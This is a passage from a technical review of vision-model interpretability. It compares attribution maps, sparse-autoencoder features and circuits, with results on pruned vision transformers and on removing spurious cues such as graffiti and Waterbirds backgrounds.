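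Instance circuits can include information that attention carries. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed while computing the links, so their circuits, like those built with LibraGrad's correction, don't show how the model computed those weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits reflect attention only indirectly and do not fully capture causal relations.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how well a CLT imitates the MLPs by running CLIP ViT-B/32 with a CLT in their place. The unchanged model was right 80.42% of the time on 100 ImageNet classes.

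| MLPs replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 layers | 80.72% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 layers | 80.72% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 layers | 80.78% | 75.36% |
| All 12 layers | 80.86% | 68.90% |

The test behind the excellent class-token results is easy, because the patches still pass through the original MLPs and the class token receives accurate information from them through attention. When the CLT handles every token, small errors in the early layers build up. Ordinary transcoders did about as well (70.10% with all layers replaced), so writing to later layers did not make the imitation more accurate. Chen and colleagues' dictionary has half as many concepts per layer as this one and allows far fewer to fire at once, so it may follow the network less closely.

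Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each earlier layer contributes to a later MLP's output, using the formula for SRD's sharing ratio with layers in place of image positions. For patches, most of the predicted output came from concepts in the same layer, while for the class token, many earlier layers contributed. Keeping only the four highest-scoring layers when predicting the last MLP's output left accuracy at 80.56%, and removing only the highest-scoring layer lowered it to 74.94%.

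These scores describe the CLT, which may compute the right output differently from the network. Ameisen and colleagues describe a language model in which "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. A CLT represents this as a few early features that write directly to later layers, which makes the diagram easier to read but leaves out the mutual reinforcement. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in their CLT-based model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. A long link from a colour in layer 1 to an object in layer 10 is therefore less trustworthy than a link between neighbouring layers.

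Transcoders may not always be necessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features in language models closely resemble single MLP neurons. If the same is true of vision transformers, researchers could read some links from the model's own weights and avoid the error transcoders introduce when they imitate an MLP.

### From fire to "angry"

Single-image circuits are especially interesting for abstract concepts, which have no appearance of their own. An icon can suggest anger, for example, with flames and a frowning face. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues ask whether CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts through concrete ones like these. Metonymy is the use of one thing to stand for something related to it.

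They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer. For each icon, they computed links as activation times gradient and kept only the positive ones. They then gave the word's logit a score of 1 and passed that score back, dividing it among the concepts in proportion to their links. If "fire" has a link of 3 to "angry" and "face" has a link of 1, "fire" receives 0.75 and "face" 0.25. This is close to LRP's basic rule, applied to concepts instead of neurons, although it ignores evidence against the word.

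In CLIP, most of the score went to the early and middle layers, where colours and shapes dominate. The share of objects, written text and abstract ideas grew with depth. For icons that spell out the word, the circuit followed a different route, from simple visual features to text features, so the model was partly relying on the written word. Three annotators judged 300 of the high-scoring links. Where a majority agreed, 74.6% of the links had a recognisable relation to the abstract word, compared with 22.9% for mismatched words.

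Ding and colleagues tested the circuits by adding noise to the highest-scoring concepts. Fairly strong noise on concepts that carried half of the score cut the probability of the correct word to about a seventh, while noise on random concepts had almost no effect. Keeping the circuit alone was not enough to restore the logit, but keeping it along with the most active 3–4% of the concepts outside it nearly did. A random circuit of the same size failed even with all the outside concepts restored. This is good evidence that the concepts matter to the prediction.

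The names of the concepts are less certain. Ding and colleagues label a concept by checking which items tend to appear in the icons that activate it, then keep only the labels for items present in the icon under study. A concept that responds to both red and circles is called "red" when the icon has no circle. This sensibly combines evidence from the dataset and the single image, but it also ensures that every label fits the picture, even if the concept was responding to something else.

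The labels also affect what we can learn about training from the circuits. Ding and colleagues compared each concrete concept's score with how often its name appears alongside the abstract word in CLIP's training captions. The average correlation was only about 0.07, and they conclude that caption statistics do not explain the circuits. But wrong or vague labels would also weaken the correlation, as would captions that omit what the picture shows. For example, few people who post an angry icon mention that it is red. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same images, remove captions that mention both "fire" and "angry" from one training set, and compare the circuits.

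## Do maps, features and circuits change together?

If maps, features and circuits all describe the same computation, a change that simplifies a network by one measure should tend to simplify it by the others. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by pruning vision transformers and measuring the same models with methods from all three families. Pruning sets many of a trained network's weights to zero, usually so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.

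Research on sparse language models gave some reason to expect pruning to help. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was not zero. These models' circuits for simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 nodes and nine edges. If pruning had the same effect, it would make existing image models easier to explain with little extra computation.

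### Five measurements of the same models

Zhang used DeiT-III and DeiT-B, two vision transformers with 12 blocks each. Zhang pruned most of the models with Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input activation, and others with magnitude pruning, which uses only weight size. After removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang trained the models further to recover accuracy, either on the image labels or by distillation, in which the pruned model is trained to match another model's outputs.

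Extra training can change a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned a dense model as a control. The evaluation, called IMPACT, compares all these models at five levels.

| Level | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Weights | How cleanly the connections in an MLP separate into groups |
| Neurons | How well a unit tells one class from the others, and how widely its activity spreads over classes |
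| SAE features | The same two measures, for features of the class token after the last block |
| Class circuits | The share of nodes needed to reproduce the model's decisions about one class |
| Attribution maps | Insertion and deletion |

To find the circuits, Zhang divided each model into 74,160 nodes. A node is one hidden MLP unit, one head's query, key or value, or one dimension of the output of an attention layer, an MLP or a layer normalisation. The search gives each node a score and keeps the node if its score is positive. Otherwise, it replaces the node's activation with the average at that token position. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores together to find a circuit that uses few nodes but makes the same decisions about the class as the full model. Gao and colleagues had used a similar search, whereas Vi-CD tests one edge at a time.

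Larger circuits can imitate a model more closely, so comparing sizes is fair only at equal fidelity. Zhang measures fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose the model labels 10 of 100 test images "zebra". A circuit that never outputs "zebra" agrees with it on the other 90, so p is 0.9. But p_e is also 0.9, so κ is zero. For each class, Zhang finds the lowest κ among the models' full circuits, then cuts every model's circuit down to the smallest size that still reaches that κ.

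### More modular weights, equally large circuits

To measure modularity, Zhang treats each MLP as a graph and splits its units into 12 groups. Each group's score is the weight of the connections leaving it divided by the weight of all its connections. For example, if a group's connections have a total weight of 10, and those leaving it have a weight of 4, the group scores 0.4. The sum of the 12 scores is lower when the groups are more separate. The modularity gap is the difference between this sum and the average sum for randomly shuffled weights.

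The gap was 0.27 in both the dense model and the finetuned control. It rose to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed. Much of the increase comes from which weights survived rather than their size. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights among the positions they already occupied, the gap was 0.33 at 70% and 0.48 at 90%.

Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. At matched fidelity, they took up between 15.0% and 15.9% of the nodes in both dense and pruned models. They contained far fewer weights after pruning, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The circuits of different classes did not become more separate either. They shared 2.66% of nodes in the dense model and 3.11% at 90% sparsity.

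This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models were much sparser and were trained with sparse weights from the start. However, they measured circuits by counting edges, so part of their 16-fold reduction may arise in the same way. Fewer edges would still make a circuit easier to trace by hand, whatever the reason for the reduction, because the person tracing it has to follow its edges.

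In a separate test, Zhang examined whether pruning spreads information about a class over more units. Zhang trained simple classifiers on the most informative MLP units in a block and measured how often they scored an image of the class above an image of another class. In the early blocks, classifiers using the best single unit did so 78.2% of the time in the finetuned control and 76.6% after 70% Wanda pruning. With eight units, the figures were 88.4% and 88.0%, so there was almost no spreading. At 90% sparsity, the figures fell to 70.2% for one unit and 85.7% for eight, which suggests that the early blocks had lost some information about the classes.

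### How the search affects the size of a circuit

The differences in circuit size are small enough that the search could have produced or hidden them. Zhang shows that several reasonable ways to run the search would have led to other conclusions. The table compares the dense model with the 90% model. Its rows use different sets of classes, so the sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Choice | With the alternative | With Zhang's choice |
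|---|---|---|
| Order of the training images | Images of the class first: pruned circuits 6.1 points larger | Shuffled: 1.5 points larger |
| Task | Sort all 1,000 classes: shared nodes rise from 11.9% to 25.0% | One class against the rest: from 2.7% to 3.1% |
| Layer normalisation | Free rescaling: pruned circuits 2.3 points smaller | Limited rescaling: 0.3 points larger |
| Measure of fidelity | Plain agreement: pruned circuits have 14.2% of the nodes | Kappa: 15.9% |

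Layer normalisation can let one node produce the same output as many. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the evidence for "zebra", and the normalisation divides the total by a standard deviation of 10, giving 1. Removing nine of the nodes cuts the total to 1, but if the standard deviation also falls to 1, the result is still 1. When Zhang held the divisor at its value in the full model, circuits trained on the labels lost 22.6 points of accuracy in the dense model and 11.3 in the 90% model. Letting the divisor change therefore makes circuits look smaller than they should, and the effect is larger for dense circuits than for pruned ones.

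Holding the divisor fixed during the search reduced some circuits to zero nodes, so Zhang divides by the full model's value or the current one, whichever is larger. This rule is sensible because it stops a circuit from amplifying its signals more than the full model did. But the finding that pruned circuits are no smaller depends on the rule. Without it, the circuits of both distilled models were smaller than the dense model's on average, although the uncertainty was too large to be sure of either difference.

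A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reports the same rescaling problem in language models trained with Gao and colleagues' method. It also reports that the search found a circuit for a nonsensical task, completing sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, though the model had no reason to have learned this rule. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she".

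Zhang found the same with images. Circuits trained to label pictures of one class as another, such as pizzas as zebras, matched these swapped labels on 92.9% of new images while using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. A search that rewards correct labels can evidently create a rule the model doesn't use, so Zhang trains circuits to match the model's own decisions. This removes the reward for creating a different rule, but the circuit could still reach the same decision in a different way from the model. In the LessWrong experiments, some nodes changed their meaning inside the circuit. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names after the search had removed the nodes outside the circuit.

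The search also finds different circuits from one run to the next. Two runs that used the images in the same order found circuits of nearly the same size, but even these had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.65. Vi-CD's repeated circuits for one class overlapped to a similar degree. Zhang therefore compares the size and overlap of circuits and doesn't interpret individual nodes. This seems wise, since several circuits can be equally valid even in theory.

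### Giving a class its weights back

A circuit's size means little if the circuit contains the wrong nodes. To check the nodes, Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights with Wanda and skipped the recovery training. The pruned model's accuracy averaged 70% on 100 classes. One class at a time, Zhang then restored the missing weights between the nodes of that class's dense-model circuit. The restored weights made up 3.6% of all the weights in the blocks, or about three million.

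Average accuracy on the class rose to 84%, and the restoration undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the class. Restoring the circuits of other classes undid at most 42%, and restoring random sets of nodes at most 22%. In a stricter comparison, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and Wanda score. The weights inside undid 94% of the damage and those outside 8%, and the weights inside did better in all 100 classes. On DeiT-B, the figures were 79% and 13%.

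Zhang also compared the circuits with simpler ways of choosing weights for a class. One scores each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, where L is the model's loss on images of the class. This is the absolute value of gradient times input, with weights in place of pixels.

| Damage undone | After Wanda pruning | After magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| The class's circuit | 95% | 82% |
| Wanda scores computed on images of the class | 65% | 55% |
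| Gradient times weight, in the dense model | 39% | 66% |

Using gradients from the pruned model to choose which weights to restore worked much worse. After Wanda pruning, restoring those weights raised the share of other images that the model assigned to the class by 80 percentage points. A gradient estimates the effect of one small change, so it poorly predicts the effect of restoring three million weights together. The learned circuit avoids this problem because the search tests the nodes in combination.

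This is the paper's strongest evidence that class circuits contain what a class depends on. However, it applies only to circuits from the dense model, not the pruned models, and it doesn't show that the circuit is the only set of weights that would work.

Classes with larger circuits in the dense model also tended to lose more accuracy when the model was pruned to 90% sparsity, with a rank correlation of 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning. This is partly because the model was less confident about those classes before pruning. When Zhang predicted accuracy losses for unseen classes from other known factors, such as the model's confidence, adding circuit size clearly improved the predictions only for magnitude pruning.

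### Better deletion scores from a more fragile model

The attribution maps at first seem to improve with pruning. Zhang ran the deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 images, using zero as the neutral value in both, and repeated them with pixels in random order. The pruned models in this table had recovery training on the labels.

| | Dense | Finetuned control | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
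| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.084 |
| Deletion in random order | 0.394 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.093 |
| Gain over random order | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.137 | 0.009 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.354 |
| Gain over random order | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.346 | 0.261 |

The 90% model's low deletion score in the first row reflects the model's fragility, although the usual reading would be that it has by far the best maps. Deleting random pixels from its images works almost as well as deleting them in the order given by the maps, because the model loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed. It also had less confidence to lose, averaging 0.591 on intact images compared with 0.775 for the dense model. Anyone comparing maps from two different networks therefore needs the score for random deletion as a reference.

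Even with that reference, the tests give conflicting results and don't show whether pruning made the maps better or worse. At 90% sparsity, the maps' gain on deletion almost disappears, but their gain on insertion is higher than in the dense model. Dividing the insertion score by the model's initial confidence reverses the result again, with the score falling from 0.770 in the dense model to 0.577 at 90% sparsity.

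Replacing pixels with zeros may be part of the problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 and found that deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They prove that even in a linear model, gradient times input is optimal when pixels are set to zero, while the plain gradient is optimal when uniform noise is added to them. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike normal ones. Repeating Zhang's tests with blurred or inpainted pixels would show whether the pruned models are fragile in general or especially sensitive to blank areas.

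### What changed after the first version

Zhang published the study in March 2026 and has since revised it heavily. In both versions, Zhang concludes that sparse weights do not make a vision transformer simpler, but the evidence and several of the explanations have changed.

| | March 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models for comparison | Dense model | Dense model and finetuned control |
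| Highest sparsity | 70% | 90% |
| Circuits learn to match | The labels | The model's own decisions |
| Penalty on circuit size | Twice as high for the dense model | The same for all models |
| Circuit size, dense and 70% pruned | 29.0% and 41.6% of nodes | Between 15.0% and 15.9% in both |
| Interpretation | Pruning spreads a decision over more nodes | Circuits are no smaller and no less shared |

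The March version called the increase in nodes "representation spreading". The unequal penalty may have contributed, because a higher penalty produces smaller circuits. In the current version, doubling the standard penalty halved the dense model's circuits, from 15.1% to 7.5% of the nodes. The unequal penalty was probably not the only cause, because when Zhang applied the dense model's penalty to the 70% model in March, its circuits still had 40.0% of the nodes, though their accuracy fell to 83%. The current version changed several parts of the search at once, so it is hard to say which change removed the effect.

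The finetuned control overturned two other interpretations. In March, maps from a lightly pruned model had a better insertion score than those from the dense model, and Zhang suggested that light pruning might help a little. In the current version, the model with 10% of its weights removed scores 0.702 and the unpruned control scores 0.708, so the improvement came from finetuning.

The SAE results changed in the same way. The SAE left 0.75% of the variance unexplained in the dense model and 4.0% after 10% pruning. The March version presented this increase as a sign that pruned models represent images in a more distributed way. But the figure for the unpruned control is 3.9%, and pruning 70% of the weights raised it only to 5.9%, so most of the increase again came from finetuning.

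### Class by class, little moves together

Averages over all classes could hide a connection between the levels if, for example, pruning shrank the circuit and sharpened the maps for zebras but did the opposite for pizzas. Zhang therefore measured how much each level changed for each of 100 classes between the finetuned control and the model with 70% of its weights removed, and calculated rank correlations between the changes at different levels.

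Twelve of the 24 correlations involve circuits. They range from −0.15 to 0.14, and all their 95% intervals include zero. When circuit sizes were measured at matched fidelity, the largest absolute correlation was 0.13. A class whose circuit shrank was therefore not noticeably more likely to get clearer neurons, clearer features or better maps.

Three of the other correlations have intervals that exclude zero. Classes whose neurons became better at distinguishing them also tended to gain on insertion (0.27) and to have SAE features that distinguished them better (0.21). Maps also tended to gain more on insertion where the SAE features became less specific to a class (0.21), which goes against the idea of a shared improvement. With 24 comparisons, about one such result would turn up by chance, so these correlations are hints at most.

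Noise weakens correlations, and Zhang estimated by how much. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The insertion gain had a reliability of 0.79 and circuit size 0.89, so the largest correlation between circuits and maps becomes

0.15 / √(0.79 × 0.89) ≈ 0.18

The figure of 0.89 comes from only six classes. If the true value were 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 0.27, which is still weak. But some intervals for circuits extend to almost 0.35, so the experiment rules out a strong link more convincingly than a moderate one.

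The missing correlation is between changes under pruning, and it doesn't show that the methods disagree about individual images. For example, both before and after pruning, a map could mark a zebra's stripes, a stripe feature could be active, and the zebra circuit could pass through that feature. The three methods would then agree on each model, even if small changes in circuit size were unrelated to small changes in the insertion score. The measures would miss this agreement because they describe how large a circuit is or how specific a feature is, not what either contains. A test of agreement would remove the stripe feature and check whether the map and the circuit had both predicted the effect.

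The SAEs also limit the comparison. Zhang trained them only on the class token after the last block, while the circuits cover all 12 blocks. Between 68% and 86% of their features were dead (never active), compared with 37% when the dense model's SAE was trained on all tokens. Each model has its own SAE, so the results do not show whether pruning preserves particular features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines that question for language models.

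### Maps that fail while features survive

Two studies of convolutional networks report cases in which maps and features clearly did not change together. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, repeatedly pruned and retrained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. Its accuracy stayed at about 84% even with 70% of the weights removed. Maps from integrated gradients scored as most faithful at 50–70% sparsity, but by then the concepts that CRAFT found for "parachute" had become muddled. At 70% the top concept still showed parachutes, while most of the others mixed in text, buildings and abstract textures.

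This looks like a trade-off, with better maps and worse concepts, but the evidence for both changes is thin. The researchers judged the concepts by eye and for only one class. They measured the maps by how fast accuracy fell as they removed pixels, without comparing this to removing pixels in random order, so their pruned networks may just have been more fragile, like Zhang's.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests four methods of pruning on two convolutional networks trained on chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. Accuracy fell most for rare conditions, but the quality of the Grad-CAM maps depended on the pruning method and did not differ consistently between rare and common conditions. Only the methods that preserved the maps best included training after pruning, so that training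 may partly explain their results.

After the 95% of weights with the smallest magnitudes were removed from the ResNet-50 for chest X-rays, only 3.4% of the activations at the layer that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, compared with 58.4% in the unpruned model. But nearly all the gradients of the class score, which Grad-CAM uses to weight the channels, had vanished, so the maps became faint or diffuse. Because the layer was still active, a concept dictionary trained on it might still have found patterns to describe.

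The faint maps may accurately show that the classifier is broken, although Khalid and colleagues treat them as a failure of the explanation. In a ResNet-50, only averaging and a linear step separate the layer Grad-CAM usually uses from the class score. If the gradients at that layer are close to zero, the score hardly depends on the layer's features any more, however active they are.

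## Finding and removing misleading cues

Freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti, and classifiers trained on these pictures learn to treat graffiti as evidence for the class. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this because the test pictures contain graffiti too. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call such a cue harmful if it can make a classifier predict the class when the object is missing. They collected real photographs in which this happens, including bird feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet models labelled "hummingbird". The three families of methods share the practical task of finding such cues and removing their influence without damaging the classifier.

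An attribution map for a freight car with graffiti on its side would probably highlight that side. The graffiti and the car are in the same place, so the map could not show which of them the model used. It would also give a researcher little help in changing the model. Editing the graffiti out of the image would test whether the model relies on it, but would leave the model unchanged.

A dictionary could list "graffiti" and "container" as separate entries, both active on the picture. A researcher can remove either one by setting it to zero inside the network. But many entries are active at once, and the dictionary does not show which of them affect the predicted class.

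In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the feature circuit for a picture of a freight car with graffiti contains separate layer 9 features for graffiti, a container and a wheel, all feeding a "freight car" feature in layer 10. A Vi-CD circuit would be less useful for identifying the graffiti cue because inpainting the wagon also removes the graffiti, so an edge could carry information about either.

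However, attribution on the dictionary's coefficients would also show that graffiti matters to the class, without tracing links between features, so the task may not require a full circuit.

### Maps when nobody has named the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a cue to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

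To check what a model had learned, they added the cue to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. If it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the cue. If it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class, they counted it as normal. They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for integrated gradients and the hospital tag:

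| Maps compared | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant model and the tag's true position, tag present | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model and the tag's true position, tag present | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Cue-reliant and normal model, tag absent | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that maps can mark a visible cue when someone looks at the right picture. The second row is more worrying because the normal model's maps matched the tag almost as well on the dog photographs, although the model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

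Adebayo and colleagues interpret the third row as showing that users cannot detect the cue from maps if they have only pictures without it. But on their scale, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. Whether that difference is evidence of the cue depends on how much the maps of two normal models differ, which these scores do not measure.

They also tested TCAV, which produced fewer false alarms than the maps. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur. When the concept list left out the planted cue, the scores for the other concepts did not indicate a problem.

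In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some were warned about possible misleading cues. Without the warning, the median rating for the cue-reliant model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. With the warning, it was 2 with TCAV and still 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had both the warning and a TCAV concept score for the cue tended to reject the model.

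### What larger collections of maps reveal

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify the cue-reliant models among the remaining 60. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

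On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the judge was right at least 98.7% of the time using integrated-gradients maps. It did almost as well on pictures from unaffected classes without the cue, where a person would see nothing suspicious. On flat shapes, its overall accuracy was 72–83%. The differences in Adebayo and colleagues' third row could therefore contain information about the cue.

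An auditor could not easily use this information, though, because the judge had learned from 140 models trained with and without the same cue, and someone who does not know the cue cannot train those models. Concept-based explanations did worse, at 57–74%, but Cardozo and colleagues used a method that outputs only a few values, so this result is weak evidence of how SAEs with thousands of features would perform.

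The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simpler test that adds a small white square to the top-left corner of every automobile picture in the training set. On test pictures with the square, the map peaked in that corner 100% of the time for Grad-CAM and 96% for a saliency map. On pictures without it, the maps still peaked there 92% and 56% of the time. This may be because an empty corner is also informative to a model that has learned to detect the square. A peak in an empty corner would make an attentive user suspicious, but a cue such as graffiti does not always appear in the same place.

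Several newer methods look for patterns across many maps instead:

- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides pictures into segments and tabulates each segment's average attribution. It detects cues that change position and appear in only a small fraction of pictures.
- Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use correlations between attribution profiles to locate regions linked to a sensitive attribute.
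- *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps by recurring spatial patterns, then intervenes on those regions inside the trained model. This gives maps something to act on, although still a place and not a concept.

Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways to correct models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They also tested SpRAy, an older method that clusters attribution maps in the hope that each cluster represents one strategy of the model. SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or when few pictures showed the cue without its usual class, or the class without the cue. Such pictures matter most because they reveal whether the model relies on the object or the cue. Correction methods based on explanations still generally performed better than the others. The most consistent one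 adds edited pictures to the training data, each changed just enough to alter the model's decision.

### Removing one feature found in one picture

Neuhaus and colleagues had already removed misleading cues using a concept dictionary without circuit analysis. They multiply each penultimate-layer neuron's activation by its weight for a class, then apply PCA to the results for that class's training images. Each component l adds an amount α_l to the class logit, leaving no remainder because the PCA keeps as many components as the layer has neurons.

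To find the harmful components, a person looked at ten per class. For each one, the person saw an image optimised to excite it, the five training pictures with the highest values, and Grad-CAM maps of the component. Screening all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained. The correction, called SpuFix, subtracts their positive contributions:

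new logit = old logit − Σ max(α_l, 0)

If graffiti contributes 3 to a total "freight car" logit of 12, SpuFix subtracts that contribution, leaving 9. If graffiti lowers the logit, SpuFix leaves it unchanged. To apply SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's penultimate layer that varies most closely with each spurious component.

Kim, Kim and colleagues compared SpuFix with a much smaller intervention on their vision transformer. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, they built a circuit for one picture, with three features per layer. They read each circuit, identified the misleading feature and removed it. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a picture of the real object ranks above a picture containing only the cue.

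| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature found in a single picture achieved about 80% of the gain from SpuFix, which uses all the training pictures of a class. The feature evidently matters in other pictures too. SpuFix is better seen as a strong reference than as an upper bound, as Kim, Kim and colleagues call it, because another method could beat it.

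The comparison does not show that the circuit was necessary, because it has no baseline that removes the top dictionary feature without building a circuit. A fair baseline would rank the layer 9 features by their contribution to "freight car", have the same person look through the top few, and remove the one for graffiti. If this also reached an AUC of 0.904, the circuit's links would have added nothing to the repair. SpuFix is the closest existing comparison. It did slightly better without a circuit, but it used a different dictionary and much more data.

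The nearly unchanged overall accuracy could also mask a large drop in the seven edited classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, 50 per class, so a fall of 0.001 means about 50 more misclassified pictures. If all of them were in the edited classes, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by about 14 percentage points. Separate figures for the seven classes would show whether the model still recognises a freight car with graffiti on it.

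### Shortcut or accidental link?

Kim, Kim and colleagues knew which cues to look for, but in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng try to find them automatically from the global links of their cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They flag a concept if it has a strong raw link to the class concept but rarely fires with it in pictures of the class. They call a concept causal if it has a strong link and often fires with the class. In a supervised vision transformer, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which Neuhaus and colleagues had also flagged.

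This rule conflicts with the weighting in Chen and colleagues' global circuit, which treats the same pattern as probable interference. A flagged concept could therefore be a real cue or a result of overlapping directions, and two known examples are too few to establish how often the rule is right. Removing every flagged concept and measuring the effect on the class would help distinguish real cues from interference.

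The rule can also miss the most common cues. If almost every freight car had graffiti, the "graffiti" concept would often fire with that class, and the rule would count it as causal. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining pictures from three datasets, which helps only if the datasets do not share the bias. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses SAE concepts to find biases in a dataset. It recovers known background biases and finds unrecorded ones in ImageNet, but a bias in the pictures does not prove that a particular classifier relies on it.

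### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset is a standard test for removing misleading cues. Most of its training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so classifiers do badly on waterbirds with a land background. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final representations, then used their circuits to correct it.

They built one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. Concepts in both circuits should describe the birds, while concepts in only one should describe the background. They removed the background concepts by setting each one to its average value whenever the model ran. For example, if the circuits were {beak, wings, waves} and {beak, wings, trees}, the method would remove waves and trees.

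| Accuracy | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.785 |
| SAE circuits | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| BatchTopK SAE circuits | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.765 |
| Random active concepts removed | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| CLT circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The reported 11.0% improvement is in percentage points. The method scores 0.71 for waterbirds on land, compared with 0.60 for SpLiCE, the best rival. SpLiCE describes only CLIP's final representation, using a dictionary of named concepts, and a person chose which land concepts to remove.

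Both groups in the table have land backgrounds, so a model that just became more likely to answer "waterbird" would improve on waterbirds and get worse on landbirds. Averaging the two groups accounts for this and reduces the CLT circuits' advantage over SpLiCE to 4.5 points. The CLT circuits still do best, but results for birds on water are needed to rule out new errors there.

Chen and colleagues drew this random control from highly active concepts, which makes it stronger than the one they used for their global circuit. Removing the randomly chosen concepts made the problem much worse, so the choice of concepts matters. But SpLiCE is again the only comparison method without a circuit, and it also differs in its dictionary, its layer and who chose the concepts. A cleaner baseline would compare the most active CLT concepts on land and water pictures without tracing any links. The method also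 requires knowing which pictures have which background, so it removes a cue that somebody has already identified.

### ViSAE: auditing with named concepts

*Inside the Visual Mind*, by Li, Chen, Ma and Peng, presents ViSAE, a toolbox for naming concepts. It includes 64,000 probing images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts at four levels: primitives such as "red", intermediate patterns such as "striped", objects, and scenes or actions such as "jumping". The researchers report that the images cover concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet, and that the vocabulary improves the accuracy of interpretations by 28.7% over existing concept sets.

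ViSAE trains SAEs on the probing images and uses CLIP to match each feature with a concept name. To trace a circuit, it sets one concept to zero, rebuilds the layer's activations, runs the next transformer block and records which concepts weaken.

Li and colleagues audited a model by comparing the concepts in correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, covering 38 classes and about 1,900 failures. They sorted the failures into seven types, including background shortcuts, colour bias and confusion between an object and its parts, such as calling a canoe a paddle. The comparison can suggest where to look for misleading cues, but a concept that is common in failures may not have caused them.

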